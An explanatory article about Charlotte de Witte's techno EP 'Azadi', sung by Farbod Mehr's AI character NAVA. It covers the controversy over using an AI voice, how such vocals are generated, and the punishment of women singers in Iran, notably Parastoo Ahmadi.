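# Charlotte de Witte's "Azadi" and the dispute over its AI singer, NAVA

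## The record, the AI singer and the reaction

"Azadi" is a three-track techno record by the Belgian DJ Charlotte de Witte, released on 5 November 2026. All of the singing on it comes from NAVA, an AI-generated character. Techno is electronic dance music built on repeated machine rhythms, usually with few vocals or none, but here the vocals convey the record's message. NAVA represents women in Iran, where the authorities restrict women from singing alone before audiences that include men. Some listeners welcomed the record as a gesture of support. Others disliked the use of AI, or asked why de Witte had not hired an Iranian woman to sing.

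Someone can hold either of those objections without the other. A person who accepts AI in music can still think that this job should have gone to an Iranian singer, and a person who dislikes AI voices would dislike this one even if the record had nothing to do with Iran.

### De Witte and the release

De Witte was born in Ghent and is a DJ and producer who runs the label KNTXT. She has been voted the world's best techno DJ seven years running in the annual polls of DJ Mag, a British dance music magazine, most recently just before "Azadi" appeared. In the magazine's publicly voted general Top 100, she was 14th in 2022. She is sixth in the latest list, according to NPO Radio 1's *Vrouwen aan de top in de dj-wereld*, and the highest placed of its thirteen women. DJ Mag also credits her as the first techno act, and the first woman, to close the main stage of Tomorrowland, the large Belgian festival.

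So a decision by de Witte reaches far more people than the same decision by an ordinary techno producer. The choice of singer was also plainly hers, since she releases her own music on KNTXT and no outside label had a say in it. KNTXT also released her eleven-track debut album, which Besnos (2025) reviewed in *Charlotte de Witte drops dancefloor-driven, 11-track odyssey via KNTXT* a year before "Azadi".

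De Witte had already taken a public stand earlier that year. We Rave You's *Charlotte de Witte speaks out amid ongoing sexual misconduct allegations* (2026) reported that in February 2026 she responded to a wave of sexual misconduct allegations in techno with a written statement calling for safety and collective accountability.

De Witte had worked with a human singer before. The French singer, DJ and producer Marion Di Napoli is on every track of her 2024 record "Sanctum", and de Witte said she had loved Di Napoli's voice for years. Mixmag NL's *Charlotte de Witte releases brand new "Sanctum" EP* (2024), which reads like publicity, praises the "human warmth" that the vocals bring to the drums. Hiring a vocalist was a normal way for de Witte to make a record, which gives the question about an Iranian singer some of its force.

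"Azadi" is an EP with three tracks, "Azadi", "Omid" and "Tales Of The Desert". *Azadi* is Persian for "freedom" and *omid* for "hope". *Azadi* is also the last word of "Zan, zendegi, azadi" ("Woman, life, freedom"), the slogan of the protests that spread across Iran in 2022, so an Iranian listener would recognise the title as political. In the publicity picture, NAVA fills the foreground and de Witte stands behind.

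All proceeds go to FEMENA, according to Johan schrijft's *Techno dj Charlotte de Witte zet zich in voor lot Iraanse vrouwen* (2026), an article by the freelance journalist Johan Peters on his own site. FEMENA is a non-governmental organisation that supports women who defend human rights, along with feminist organisations and movements, in the Middle East, North Africa and Asia. A donation to FEMENA may do a good deal for women's rights, but it does not give an Iranian performer the fee and credit that hiring a singer would have. The amount donated also depends on how many people buy or play the record, so a fan who avoids it because of the AI voice slightly reduces the donation.

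### What kind of voice NAVA has

The British-Iranian artist Farbod Mehr created NAVA with AI in early 2026 as a social media character who would give a voice to women silenced in Iran. One of NAVA's songs had drawn a strong response there before de Witte took an interest.

An unrelated human singer also performs as NAVA. She was born in Tehran, lives in Italy and combines electronic music with Persian instruments, according to her biography in Linecheck's *NAVA*, which also mentions dark techno mixes. The two acts are easy to confuse because they share a name, a country of origin and some musical styles.

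Producers have several ways to put a voice on a track without a singer in the studio, and the method they use affects who has a claim on the result.

The oldest of them in dance music is the sample, a piece of an existing recording that a producer cuts, loops or distorts. However strange it sounds, somebody sang it, and that singer can in principle receive credit and payment.

A singing synthesiser, such as Yamaha's Vocaloid, sings a melody and words that the user enters. Traditional versions assemble the singing from sounds that a vocalist recorded for the purpose. The vocalist agreed to supply those sounds but never sang the song itself.

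An AI-generated vocal comes from a trained model, and no person sings the performance. The model learns from existing recordings (its training data), usually so many that no single singer is the source of the voice. A voice clone is an AI-generated vocal that imitates one identifiable person, with or without that person's consent.

Peters describes NAVA as a character created with AI and names no woman whose voice it copies. On that description, "AI-generated vocal" is the right term, not "voice clone". This probably explains why critics object that a woman could have been on the record and was not, rather than naming a person whose voice was cloned.

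### The reaction, in order

De Witte presented the collaboration on her Facebook page before the release, with the argument that NAVA, unlike a real woman in Iran, cannot be arrested for singing. DJ Mag covered the announcement and the first responses from fans. On 3 November, two days before the record came out, Peters summarised those responses in Dutch under a subheading that translates as "Not everyone equally enthusiastic". The criticisms he passes on are these:

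- The use of AI is objectionable in itself, which he describes as the main thrust of the criticism.
- De Witte should have used an Iranian singer of flesh and blood instead of an AI character.
- An AI-generated voice sounds unfeeling and detached from reality.

On the other side he reports one defence from fans, and adds an argument of his own to the one de Witte had made:

- NAVA already means something to many people in Iran and beyond.
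- An Iranian artist would find it very difficult, and certainly not safe, to take part in such a project, if only because the money goes to FEMENA, which Iran's rulers would not like.

Peters thinks there is something to be said for both views.

The third complaint has been translated, and the Dutch word used, *ongevoelig*, can mean either "unfeeling" or "insensitive". The fan may have meant that the voice has no emotion in it, or that it is tactless to have an artificial woman speak for real ones. Peters writes that the voice "sounds" this way, which slightly favours the first reading.

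The story reached a general audience on 17 November, twelve days after the release. Euronews wrote in the headline of *Computer love or hate* (2026) that the collaboration "divides techno fans", and it ran the story in about a dozen languages, including Persian.

### What "divides fans" can mean

A headline about divided fans suggests two sizeable groups. Euronews was more careful in the summary underneath, writing that the choice "has not gone down well with some of her fans", which would be true even if only a few dozen people were annoyed. In the summaries of the Italian and French versions, Euronews' *Charlotte de Witte e l’IA* (2026) and Euronews' *Charlotte de Witte* (2026), it used the still milder wording that the choice did not please everyone, which is true of almost any record by a famous DJ.

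Peters gives no numbers for either side. He paraphrases two individual critics and refers to supporters as a group. His story is good evidence that the objections exist and of roughly what they are. Like almost any story built on online comments, it is very weak evidence of how common they are.

People who are angry or delighted have more reason to comment than people who think the track is fine, so the comments are not a random sample of de Witte's listeners. Journalists then choose which comments to quote, and a sharp question is more interesting than a row of heart symbols. Some commenters may not be fans, since a post about AI and Iran can easily reach people beyond a DJ's usual followers. This doesn't make the critics wrong, but their comments can't be used to estimate what share of de Witte's audience agrees with them.

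The comments that Peters relays also came before the release, so those fans were responding to an announcement, a picture, a statement of intent and, at most, a preview of the music. The fan who found the voice unfeeling may have heard a clip or one of NAVA's earlier songs, or may have been thinking of AI voices in general. Opinions could have shifted either way once people had heard or danced to all three tracks.

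Streaming, sales and chart figures count plays and purchases without distinguishing curious sceptics from admirers. Some listeners will also have heard the tracks in a club or on a playlist without learning that the singer is artificial. Raw totals would be of little use, because almost anything de Witte releases finds a large audience. A comparison with "Sanctum", which had a human vocalist throughout, would be more useful, though the songs, the season and the publicity would still differ. DJ Mag's voters gave de Witte her seventh techno title before "Azadi" came out, so it doesn't reflect their reaction to the record.

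The most serious gap is that Peters does not identify the commenters by nationality or sex. De Witte offered NAVA as a representative of Iranian women, so their opinion should count for more than that of techno fans in general. The person who asked for a human singer could be an Iranian vocalist who would have liked the work, or a Belgian clubber who dislikes AI and found a good argument against it. The supporters who pointed to NAVA's importance in Iran might be Iranians describing their own experience or people repeating what they had read.

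## How NAVA was made and found an audience in Iran

Fans who defend "Azadi" cite what NAVA means to people in Iran. Their main evidence is one Instagram video, a new version of an early twentieth-century Persian song mourning young people who died for their country. The video had more than 13 million views by mid-March 2026. Much of what outsiders know about NAVA comes from its creator, Farbod Mehr.

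### The artist

Mehr, born in Iran in 1991, went to a Tehran high school for gifted pupils and started art college in London in 2010. He earned a first-class degree in architecture at Central Saint Martins, according to *Farbod M Mehr*, a biography by the gallery Emergeast. His pictures combine geometry with themes from Persian culture and mysticism. Galleries in London, Dubai and Tehran have shown them, and the Oriental Museum at Durham University has his work in its permanent collection. He was still exhibiting in Tehran in 2022. *Farbod Mehr*, his profile on the online art marketplace Saatchi Art, also lists a fashion line called The Bad Shepherd and a design studio under his own name.

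He also makes music. Soundcharts' *Farbod Mehr*, a page on a music data site, describes him as a dedicated musician and mentions collaborations with Google DeepMind without describing them. Biographies like these exist to promote an artist, so they are more reliable on schools and dates than on the artist's importance. But if Mehr is a musician, he may have contributed more to NAVA's vocals than a text prompt.

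eWeek's *AI Singer Nava Becomes a Symbol of Resistance for Iranians* (2026) reported that Mehr said he designed NAVA to represent Iranian women. So a man invented the character and speaks for it. The fans whose complaints Johan schrijft relayed don't mention this, though it makes the question of why de Witte did not hire an Iranian woman more pressing. She did work with an Iranian-born artist, Mehr, on "Azadi".

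### The face

Mehr drew on three kinds of picture for NAVA's face, according to The National's *Iranians embrace AI singer Nava's revolutionary anthem* (2026):

- archival portraits of women from the Qajar era, when the Qajar dynasty ruled Iran (from the late eighteenth century to 1925);
- the faces of women who follow Mehr on Instagram;
- images of women in Iranian art.

NAVA has a black bob, pale skin, blue eyes and high cheekbones. Mehr calls the image "a collective portrait, made by you, shaped by history, reborn through art". That describes the source pictures better than the finished face, because a neutral average of them would probably not look much like NAVA. Most Iranians have brown eyes, and Qajar portraits tend to show round faces with heavy, joined eyebrows. Either Mehr asked for the blue eyes or he kept them when the software produced them. He is open about the importance of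 such choices, and wrote on LinkedIn that "anyone can generate a face" and "what's rare is taste".

One way to combine faces with an image generator is to supply several reference pictures, which the program converts into numbers describing their features, and ask for a new face that draws on all of them. Another is to train an existing model further on a small collection of pictures until it produces similar faces on request. The National does not report which method Mehr used, how much each group of pictures contributed, or whether his followers knew he was using their faces.

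Once Mehr had a face he liked, he could use it as the reference for every later picture and video, which is the usual way to keep an invented person recognisable across posts. NAVA needs this because the character does more than sing. Johan schrijft describes social media posts that show NAVA walking around London and travelling. Mehr has discussed the use of AI in his own posts, but a viewer who saw a clip without his comments could easily take NAVA for a real woman.

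### When NAVA first appeared

NAVA must have been created before early 2026, the date Peters gives on Johan schrijft. On 16 March 2026, The National reported Mehr's statement that NAVA had gained over half a million followers in five months. Those five months would have begun around the middle of October 2025, or earlier if Mehr made the statement some time before the article appeared. The National also mentions a hologram of NAVA at a concert in Dubai "last year", meaning 2025.

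NAVA became widely known in early 2026, which probably explains Peters's date. He refers readers to a Guardian article from March of that year.

### How a text-to-song model produces singing

People usually make complete AI-generated vocals with a text-to-song model, such as Suno, which turns lyrics and a description of style into a finished recording.

Such models work on compressed audio because raw sound waves contain too much data. A stereo recording at CD quality holds 44,100 measurements a second for each of its two channels, or about 16 million numbers in a three-minute song. Developers therefore begin by training two neural networks, an encoder that turns each short slice of sound into a compact code and a decoder that rebuilds the sound from that code. Training adjusts both networks until the copy sounds close to the original.

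In some systems the code is made of tokens, which are whole numbers that each refer to an entry in a learned list of sound patterns. Other systems use latents, which are short lists of decimal numbers. Suppose a token system cuts the sound into 50 slices a second and describes each slice with four tokens, one for a rough version and three for successive corrections. A three-minute song would take 50 × 4 × 180 = 36,000 tokens, while the original recording has about 440 times as many numbers.

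Developers then train a second model on a large number of recordings in this compressed form, along with their lyrics and descriptions of genre, mood, instruments and type of voice. If the system uses tokens, the model can work much as a chatbot does. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far and the text that the user typed. The program picks one at random according to those probabilities and repeats the process until the song is finished. With x₁ to x_T for the tokens and c for the lyrics and style description, the probability of a whole song is

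p(x₁, …, x_T | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}, c)

Systems that use latents more often rely on diffusion. The program starts with random noise in the format of a compressed song and removes a little of the noise at each of many steps. At every step the model can make two predictions of what the clean song looks like, one that takes the user's text into account and one that ignores it. The program then exaggerates the difference:

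guided prediction = prediction without text + w × (prediction with text − prediction without text)

A larger w ties the song more closely to the description, though too large a value makes the sound harsh or unnatural.

Users don't have to write a melody for either kind of system. The model is trained on so many songs paired with their lyrics that it can produce pitch, rhythm, breaths and accompaniment together. Persian lyrics are harder because the script normally leaves out short vowels, including both vowels in *vatan* ("homeland"). A user may therefore have to respell a line in Latin letters to get the right pronunciation.

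The model's output is partly random, so the same lyrics and description give a different performance each time, often in a different voice. That hardly matters for a single song, but a character like NAVA needs one recognisable voice. To keep the voice consistent, a producer can give the model an earlier clip to imitate, or use voice-conversion software, which changes the tone of a recorded voice but keeps its words, melody and timing.

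The decoder turns the finished code into sound, normally a full mix of voice and instruments. A techno producer usually wants only the vocal track, so separation software estimates how much of the sound at each moment and pitch belongs to the voice and filters out the rest. Developers train this software on songs whose vocal and instrumental tracks they have separately. Traces of drums or strings can remain, and the voice may lose some of its breath and brightness.

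After that, the producer works as they would with a human singer's stem, cutting out phrases, looping them, shifting the pitch and adding echo or reverb. The speed usually has to change too. A phrase of 16 beats lasts 9.6 seconds at 100 beats a minute but only 7.1 seconds at 135, a common techno tempo. Playing the phrase faster would raise its pitch by just over five semitones, so producers use software that changes the speed without changing the pitch. Large changes in speed make any voice sound metallic. Some of what a listener finds artificial in a techno vocal may therefore come from the producer's editing, whether the singer is a person or an AI.

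### What is known about NAVA's voice

It is unclear whether Mehr used a text-to-song model for NAVA. He wrote on LinkedIn that the models are free and the tools are everywhere, but he names none of them in the part The National quotes. Neither The National nor eWeek identifies the music software or reports whether a person sang at any stage, though Mehr may have explained this elsewhere. eWeek describes the melody of NAVA's best-known song as a blend of classical Iranian elements and contemporary French folk. A user could enter that description into a text-to-song service, but a musician could also compose such a melody.

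The difference matters for the argument about "Azadi". If Mehr entered lyrics and a description, the only singers involved are the ones in the training data. If he or someone else recorded a guide vocal and converted it into NAVA's voice, then a person sang the performance and would have a claim to credit, and "AI-generated vocal" would be the wrong term. If that singer was an uncredited woman, the critics' question about hiring would look quite different, although nothing in the coverage suggests this.

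Johan schrijft describes "Azadi" as a collaboration between de Witte and Mehr. It does not report who wrote the lyrics, whether Mehr made new vocals for the record, or how much de Witte altered them.

### "Javanan-e Vatan"

NAVA became famous with a song that was already well known, "Az Khoon-e Javanan-e Vatan" ("From the blood of the youth of the homeland"), or "Javanan-e Vatan" for short. It is a poem by Aref Qazvini, a revolutionary poet and songwriter of the early twentieth century. According to The National, he wrote it in the aftermath of the Constitutional Revolution, which forced the shah to accept a constitution and an elected parliament in 1906. The poem commemorates those who died, and in the line that gives the song its popular name, tulips blossom from their blood. Red tulips are a traditional symbol of martyrdom in Iran, and the emblem on the Islamic Republic's flag is shaped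 like one.

Singers have returned to the song during later upheavals. Mohammad-Reza Shajarian, one of the most admired modern Persian classical singers, recorded it for his album *Raz-e Del* in 1979, when the Islamic revolution toppled the shah. Parastoo Ahmadi performed it at the start of the 2022 protests and again at a 2024 concert, for which the authorities arrested her.

NAVA's version spread in early 2026, during the government's violent crackdown on protests and the US and Israeli strikes on Iran. Peters, on Johan schrijft, describes Qazvini's lines as a call to resist authoritarianism and imperialism. The verses that The National translates are closer to a lament. They describe sleepless nights, rivers of tears and trampled justice, but don't name an oppressor. Listeners at the time could take the dead youth in the lyrics to be protesters killed by the state or people killed in the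 air strikes.

The two Instagram comments quoted in The National's article suggest that the song can be understood in more than one way. One user called it a "historical anthem of freedom and a symbol of resistance". The other remarked how well it fits "our everlasting nation", which a patriot could write without wanting to overthrow the government. This ambiguity may have helped the song spread, but it also makes the view count a poor measure of support for the opposition.

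Both comments are also about the song and don't mention the singer. eWeek argues that the familiar poem is part of NAVA's appeal and gives the song a clearer political meaning than an AI novelty would have. This seems right, but it makes it hard to tell how much people liked NAVA and how much they liked "Javanan-e Vatan" itself. Some people might have shared any good new recording of it that week.

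Mehr has used old material for NAVA more than once. The tracks Soundcharts lists under both names include "Sari Galin", a folk song known in several versions across the region, and "Ba Man Sanama", which takes its title from a thirteenth-century poem by Rumi. None of the three titles on "Azadi" belongs to such a well-known song, so familiarity may not help de Witte's record in the same way.

### Who supplied the audience figures

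Four figures describe NAVA's reach, and they are not equally easy to check.

| Figure | Source | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 13 million Instagram views for "Javanan-e Vatan" | The National and eWeek | Yes, from the count shown on the video |
| More than 70% of the song's audience inside Iran | The Guardian, as relayed by eWeek | No, since Instagram gives this breakdown to the account's owner |
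| More than half a million followers in five months | Mehr, in The National | Partly, since the total is public |
| More than 30 million views a month on average | Mehr, in The National | Only roughly, by adding up public counts |

The 70% figure for views from inside Iran matters most for the dispute over "Azadi", because it separates people in Iran from Iranians abroad and foreigners. It almost certainly came from Mehr, since he has access to the account's statistics. With 13 million views in total, it would mean about 9 million came from inside Iran, a country of roughly 90 million people, though one person can account for many views.

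Iran's internet restrictions make the percentage harder to interpret. The government blocks Instagram, so people in Iran generally reach it through VPNs, services that route a connection through another country. If Instagram determined location only from the connection, it would place many viewers in Tehran in the Netherlands or Germany, and the true Iranian share would be higher than 70%. It may also use other signals, such as past activity or phone settings, which can also be wrong. The National also mentions an internet blackout, when few people in Iran could have watched anything on Instagram. Many of the Iranian views presumably came from people who still had some connection or got it back.

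Still, the general claim is easy to believe. The song is in Persian and well known in Iran, and even half the reported share would mean more than 4 million views from inside the country.

These numbers are large but not exceptional for Persian protest music. Shervin Hajipour, the singer whose "Baraye" became an anthem of the 2022 protests, later released an unlicensed song called "Ashghal" ("Trash"), which had nearly 30 million views in its first 24 hours, according to Iran International, a broadcaster based outside Iran. That is about as many as Mehr reports for NAVA in an average month, although the platforms may count views differently. New Lines Magazine's *Music and Survival in Wartime Tehran* describes another human singer, Mohsen Chavoshi, as a unifying voice for Iranians during the war.

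Mehr has called NAVA "the voice of the times we're living through" (the Guardian, quoted in eWeek). By these figures, NAVA was one of several popular voices, and the others were human. That popularity still supports some fans' claim that the character means something in Iran. The figures are little guide to what Iranian women in particular think of NAVA, because none of the four separates women from men.

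### Work with Mehrad Hidden, and the holograms

Mehrad Hidden, an established singer and rapper, worked with NAVA before de Witte did. Soundcharts credits the track "Hamoomi" to him, Mehr and NAVA. He was a founding member of the Iranian hip-hop group Zedbazi, and his music ranges from gangsta rap to grunge, according to Seelectronics' *MEHRAD HIDDEN*. NAVA also appeared as a hologram at his 2025 concert in Dubai. A stage hologram of this sort is usually a video projected onto a transparent screen, with a recorded vocal, so it can appear alongside live performers but can't respond to them unless someone operates it.

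De Witte's defenders can point to Hidden as a known Iranian musician who accepted NAVA as a partner. His involvement does not resolve the complaint about hiring, because critics wanted the job to go to a woman and Hidden is a man.

More appearances were due in Washington and Toronto in April 2026, according to a Guardian report relayed by eWeek in March. Toronto was an obvious choice because demonstrations against the Iranian government there on 14 and 15 February reportedly drew up to 500,000 people, according to The New Arab's *Iranian Canadian singer Navan on Iran, identity, and cross-cultural collaboration* (2026). The crowd in either city would have been mostly people living outside Iran, a different public from the one Mehr's 70% describes.

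Iran has promoted its own AI singer. eWeek, citing the Tehran Times, reports that the singer, Avin, was part of the 41st Fajr International Music Festival, an official event. AI singers can evidently serve the state as well as its opponents, and NAVA's reputation for dissent comes more from Qazvini's song and Mehr's stated purpose than from the technology.

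## The case for the collaboration: a singer who cannot be arrested

De Witte gave her reasons in a short Facebook statement, which Johan schrijft reproduces in the original English. She wrote that "NAVA represents Iranian women banned from public performance" and that, unlike them, NAVA "can not get arrested for using her voice". She called the tracks "in their own way, a small act of resistance" and a reminder that silenced, displaced and oppressed people still have stories worth hearing.

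De Witte's case is mostly about danger, so it depends on what happens to women who sing in Iran. She doesn't argue that NAVA sings as well as a person, or that no Iranian woman could have done the job.

### The ban on solo singing

Iranian women sang in public for decades before the 1979 revolution. *Female Vocalists, Social Media, and Cultural Policy in Islamic Iran* (Siamdoust 2020), a lecture based on interviews with singers and officials, mentions Qamar-ol-Moluk Vaziri, who performed unveiled for men and women at a Tehran hotel in 1924. After the revolution, Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's first supreme leader, banned music outright, and most women singers went into exile. Music soon returned because the state found it useful, but women's solo singing did not. The ban on women's solo singing has no exact starting date. The ethnomusicologist Parmis Mozafari, quoted in Rahmani (2025), wrote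 that it began as occasional disruptions of performances and only later became a rule.

The religious grounds for the ban are weaker than its strictness suggests. Muslim jurists object to *ghina*, a kind of singing that stirs extreme excitement in the listener. In his last rulings on music, in 1988, Khomeini permitted men to sing alone, and women to sing together with men if the performance was free of corruption. Nobody asked him about a woman singing alone, which Siamdoust takes as a sign that the idea was out of the question. About six years later, people asked his successor, Ali Khamenei, who permitted it if the singing was not *ghina*, the listener took no sexual pleasure in it and nothing else about it was corrupting.

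A veiled woman singing classical Persian poetry could plausibly meet those conditions. But the Ministry of Culture and Islamic Guidance controls concerts and albums and must approve lyrics, music and album covers, according to EUAA (2024), a briefing by the European Union's asylum agency. Women can get permission to sing in a choir, alongside a man, or alone before an audience of women. Maryam Parsi, an Iranian singer living in Australia, said in Living Life Fearless' *Women Can't Sing in Iran* that mixed concerts usually need more than two women, and that the lead singer, always a man, has to sing along with them so that nobody hears their voices clearly. Even then, she said, officials often revoke the permit after the first night.

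No Iranian law names women's singing as a crime, so prosecutors rely on general offences, mainly Article 638 of the Islamic Penal Code. In the translation by the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, it provides for ten days to two months in prison or up to 74 lashes for anyone who openly commits a religiously forbidden act. The same penalty applies to an act that has no punishment of its own but that a court considers harmful to public morality. According to HANA's *Report on the Sentencing of Underground Singer Anita Papisto to 74 Lashes*, a Tehran court used this second clause against Papisto, who had posted performances on Instagram. Her passport was also confiscated and her phone line cut off, though it is unclear whether the court ordered either.

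Enforcement depends heavily on how visible a singer becomes. The musicians Siamdoust interviewed had appeared in popular online videos of women singing. State agents questioned them repeatedly, but they were eventually charged with collaborating with expatriate television channels because, one judge told them, no law prohibits a woman from singing solo. Some judges and agents apologised and said they admired the music. The musicians learned they could continue if they kept a low profile and made no viral videos. One singer deleted all her videos from the internet to get a permit for a women-only concert, and regretted the effort.

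The ban is still in force, but the 2022 protests made many women bolder. By late 2026 women in Tehran and elsewhere were increasingly ignoring the headscarf rules, and the authorities were enforcing them more selectively, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Carries Out Flogging of Singer, Her Team Over Concert Performance* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. New Lines Magazine described a woman cellist playing Beethoven outside a Tehran power station during the war, although the ban has never covered instruments.

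The leadership has also changed. Crowds danced in the streets at the news of Khamenei's death, and security forces opened fire on them, The Jerusalem Post reported. Since the ban rests on permits and vaguely worded offences, a new leadership could relax it without repealing any law. But the prosecutions of 2026 suggest stricter enforcement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the harshest, against Parastoo Ahmadi, as a possible sign of tighter religious rules for women after the war.

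### Parastoo Ahmadi

During the 2022 protests, Ahmadi sang "Javanan-e Vatan", the song that later made NAVA famous. The authorities opened cases against her in 2022 and 2023 over songs supporting the movement. On 11 December 2024 she released a YouTube concert filmed at a historic caravanserai, or travellers' inn, in Qom province.

The concert had no audience. CTV News describes a dimly lit stage with a single large Persian carpet, a four-piece band in black, and Ahmadi in a long, strappy gown. She wore no headscarf. In her introduction she called herself a girl who wanted to sing for the people she loved, and said this was a right she could not give up. She asked viewers to imagine the rest, and Iranians came to call it the "hypothetical concert".

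The judiciary announced a case the next day. Three days after the release, officers arrested Ahmadi in the northern province of Mazandaran and two of her musicians in Tehran. They let her go early the following morning, and later that month she had to post bail of three billion tomans. This chronology comes from Gooya News' Persian-language report *حکم ۷۴ ضربه شلاق پرستو احمدی و عوامل کنسرت کاروانسرا اجرا شد* (2026).

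Nothing more happened in public for about eighteen months. In June 2026, a court in Qom sentenced Ahmadi and eight colleagues to 74 lashes each and banned them from leaving the country and from artistic work for two years, according to Hengaw's *Parastoo Ahmadi among nine artists sentenced to flogging and professional bans* (2026). The charge was offending public decency by producing and publishing obscene and immoral content. An appeal court upheld the sentences in the autumn without a hearing. A defence lawyer said the trial court could have imposed a fine but chose one of the harshest penalties available. The lawyers believed a main purpose was to deter other performers, according to Federalna's *Iranski sud potvrdio kaznu od 74 udarca bičem za pjevačicu* (2026), which cites the BBC.

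Officials in Qom flogged Ahmadi and four of her colleagues on 23 November 2026, eighteen days after de Witte released "Azadi". The *Monthly Report* (2026) of HRANA, an Iranian human rights organisation, also records the floggings. The lawyer who announced them did not say what had happened to the remaining four defendants.

De Witte's remark about arrest therefore understates the danger, if anything. But Ahmadi's case involved more than the solo-singing ban. She sang alone, but also bareheaded, with male musicians and without a permit, and the charge does not mention singing. Saeed Dehghan, a lawyer interviewed in Radio Zamaneh's *Seventy-Four Lashes for Iranian Singer Parastoo Ahmadi*, argued that the court had no sound legal basis. He said that senior Shia clerics disagree about whether women's singing is forbidden, and that the computer crimes law the court also cited deals with prostitution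 and obscenity.

Hiwa Seyfizade's arrest is a clearer example. Officers detained her on 27 February 2025 during a live performance in Tehran, and an official said the reason was "unauthorised solo singing", according to Amnesty International.

### Shervin Hajipour

Hajipour's case often comes up alongside Ahmadi's, but the solo-singing ban never applied to him because he is a man. The state punished him for political speech. He made "Baraye" in 2022 from social media posts in which Iranians gave their reasons for protesting. The authorities arrested him soon after the song went viral and held him for several days. In March 2024 a court sentenced him to three years and eight months in prison, though he later announced that he had received a pardon. Amnesty International also reports that Mehdi Yarrahi, another man, received 74 lashes in March 2025 over a song about headscarves.

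Any Iranian who performed on "Azadi" would have risked punishment for its politics, given the track's title and the donation to FEMENA. A woman would also have risked punishment for singing.

Hajipour's later experience also supports de Witte's choice, though less obviously. In late 2025 he announced his debut album, which the culture ministry had licensed. He wrote that he had been banned from working for three years and just wanted to work. Dissidents attacked him, and one with nearly 250,000 followers called him "a regime-made figure" (Sinaiee, 2025, *Iran protest anthem crooner takes heat for official license on debut album*). A protest singer who stays in Iran and needs an income may eventually have to deal with the censors, and then loses the trust of some listeners. NAVA doesn't need an income, so officials cannot put the same pressure on the character.

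### The safety argument

De Witte's few sentences leave some steps out. Filled in, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The authorities punish women in Iran who sing alone in public.
2. An Iranian woman who sang on "Azadi" would therefore have been in danger.
3. Nobody can arrest NAVA.
4. So de Witte could make the record with NAVA without endangering anyone.
5. NAVA represents the women who cannot sing in public.
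6. So the record gives those women a voice at no risk to them.

It is hard to dispute that the authorities punish women for singing. They do it unevenly, and many women who post songs online never go to court, but a singer cannot know beforehand whether she will.

A singer on "Azadi" would also have been in more danger than the average singer, at least if she lived in Iran. The informal bargain that Siamdoust describes protects singers who stay obscure, and she would not have stayed obscure on a record by the most famous techno DJ in the world. Foreign connections add to the danger. An official told one of the singers discussed in Siamdoust's lecture that she could not travel because an exiled opposition group was organising her concerts without her knowledge. A prosecutor could make a similar accusation about a Belgian record that raises money for activists. The argument applies much less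 to singers who have settled abroad.

NAVA can't be arrested, but the Iranian authorities also silence singers by removing them from the internet. RFE/RL reported that Golsa Rahimzamani lost her Instagram account after an order from Iran's Cyber Police, and that another singer, Reyhanoo, lost hers too. An AI singer could lose its Instagram audience in the same way, although Iranian police can't detain Mehr in London to make him hand over a password.

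The weakest step in this argument is the claim that removing the singer removes the danger. The court in Qom convicted the singer and eight other people. Four of the eight were musicians and four worked on the production, according to Hengaw's *Two more musicians identified among artists prosecuted over Caravanserai Concert* (2026). All nine received the same sentence. Majid Derakhshani, a celebrated composer who plays the tar, a long-necked lute, appeared in the videos that Siamdoust discusses. He lost the right to work for a year and to travel for two, and eventually left Iran.

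If Ahmadi had stayed at home and her colleagues had added an AI-generated woman with uncovered hair, like NAVA, to the same film, a prosecutor could still have called it immoral content and charged the people who made it. A court might have been more lenient without a real bareheaded woman on the screen, but the band would have had little reason to feel safe.

Mehr and de Witte are safe mainly because they live outside Iran, and much less because their singer is an AI. A human singer who lived permanently in Ghent would also be beyond the reach of a court in Qom, and an AI voice would protect a singer inside Iran only if her colleagues there were also out of reach. Living abroad doesn't protect them completely. Mehr exhibited in Tehran as recently as 2022, and another visit would probably now be unwise.

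For listeners in Iran, merely watching a NAVA video seems fairly safe. Ahmadi's concert drew millions of views, and the authorities prosecuted the people who made it. Sharing the songs is riskier, and de Witte does not face that risk herself. The authorities have arrested distributors of music before, and the charge in Qom covered publishing as well as producing. The reports on NAVA's success mention no one in trouble for sharing "Javanan-e Vatan", but that is a patriotic song everyone knows. Sharing a track from "Azadi", which means "freedom", is probably more dangerous.

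So de Witte has a good reason not to ask a woman living in Iran to sing on the record under her own name, but she hasn't explained why she chose AI over the other safe options.

### Whether NAVA speaks for Iranian women

"Represents" can mean two things in de Witte's statement. A statue can represent the dead of a war without anyone's permission, because people understand what it stands for. A lawyer or member of parliament represents people in a stronger sense, by speaking for them, and those people can object or choose someone else.

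NAVA clearly represents Iranian women symbolically, as a statue does. Mehr designed the character to do so, and millions of people in Iran seem to have seen the result. Popularity is much weaker evidence that NAVA speaks for them. People watch a video because they like the tune, a friend sent it or they are curious about the technology, and none of these reasons gives the singer authority to speak for anyone. Even if only women had watched the video, that would show that they wanted to hear it, not that they accepted a character invented by a man in London as their spokeswoman.

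The video's popularity is evidence against the criticism that an artificial woman singing about Iran's dead insults Iranians. If Iranians had found it insulting, the video would probably have attracted ridicule instead of becoming an anthem. This suggests that a large audience in Iran did not mind, and that many people were moved.

Women singers in Iran have mostly described losing the chance to perform. Sahar Mohammadi, whose videos got her into trouble, told Siamdoust that an artist "needs to be onstage and present". After the authorities banned her from travelling, other musicians avoided her, which she found very hard. In the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *She’s a Professional Iranian Singer But is Banned from Singing on Stage*, Sepideh Jandaghi compared herself with Homayoun Shajarian, the son of Mohammad-Reza Shajarian. She said he can release albums and earn a living from them,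 while women like her never get to go on stage. A record by NAVA may draw attention to their situation, but it doesn't give Mohammadi or Jandaghi the chance to perform.

There was also no shortage of women's voices for NAVA to fill. Ahmadi's version of "Javanan-e Vatan" had reached a wide audience in 2022. The authorities object to women like Ahmadi singing the song. They were never trying to suppress the song itself, which a man had recorded decades earlier. It was in no danger of disappearing, so it did not need an artificial version to keep it in circulation.

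A good reply to this starts from the lawyers' view that the sentence was meant to deter. A flogging deters if other singers stop singing. Ahmadi now has a two-year ban on artistic work, and others may decide not to take the risk. If listeners still hear a woman's voice sing about freedom, even an artificial one, the authorities gain less from each punishment. Foreign radio stations have long worked on the same principle, broadcasting from places the censor can't reach. "Azadi" could be a small act of resistance too, provided people in Iran hear it. No figures comparable to those for NAVA's Instagram video have appeared for the techno record.

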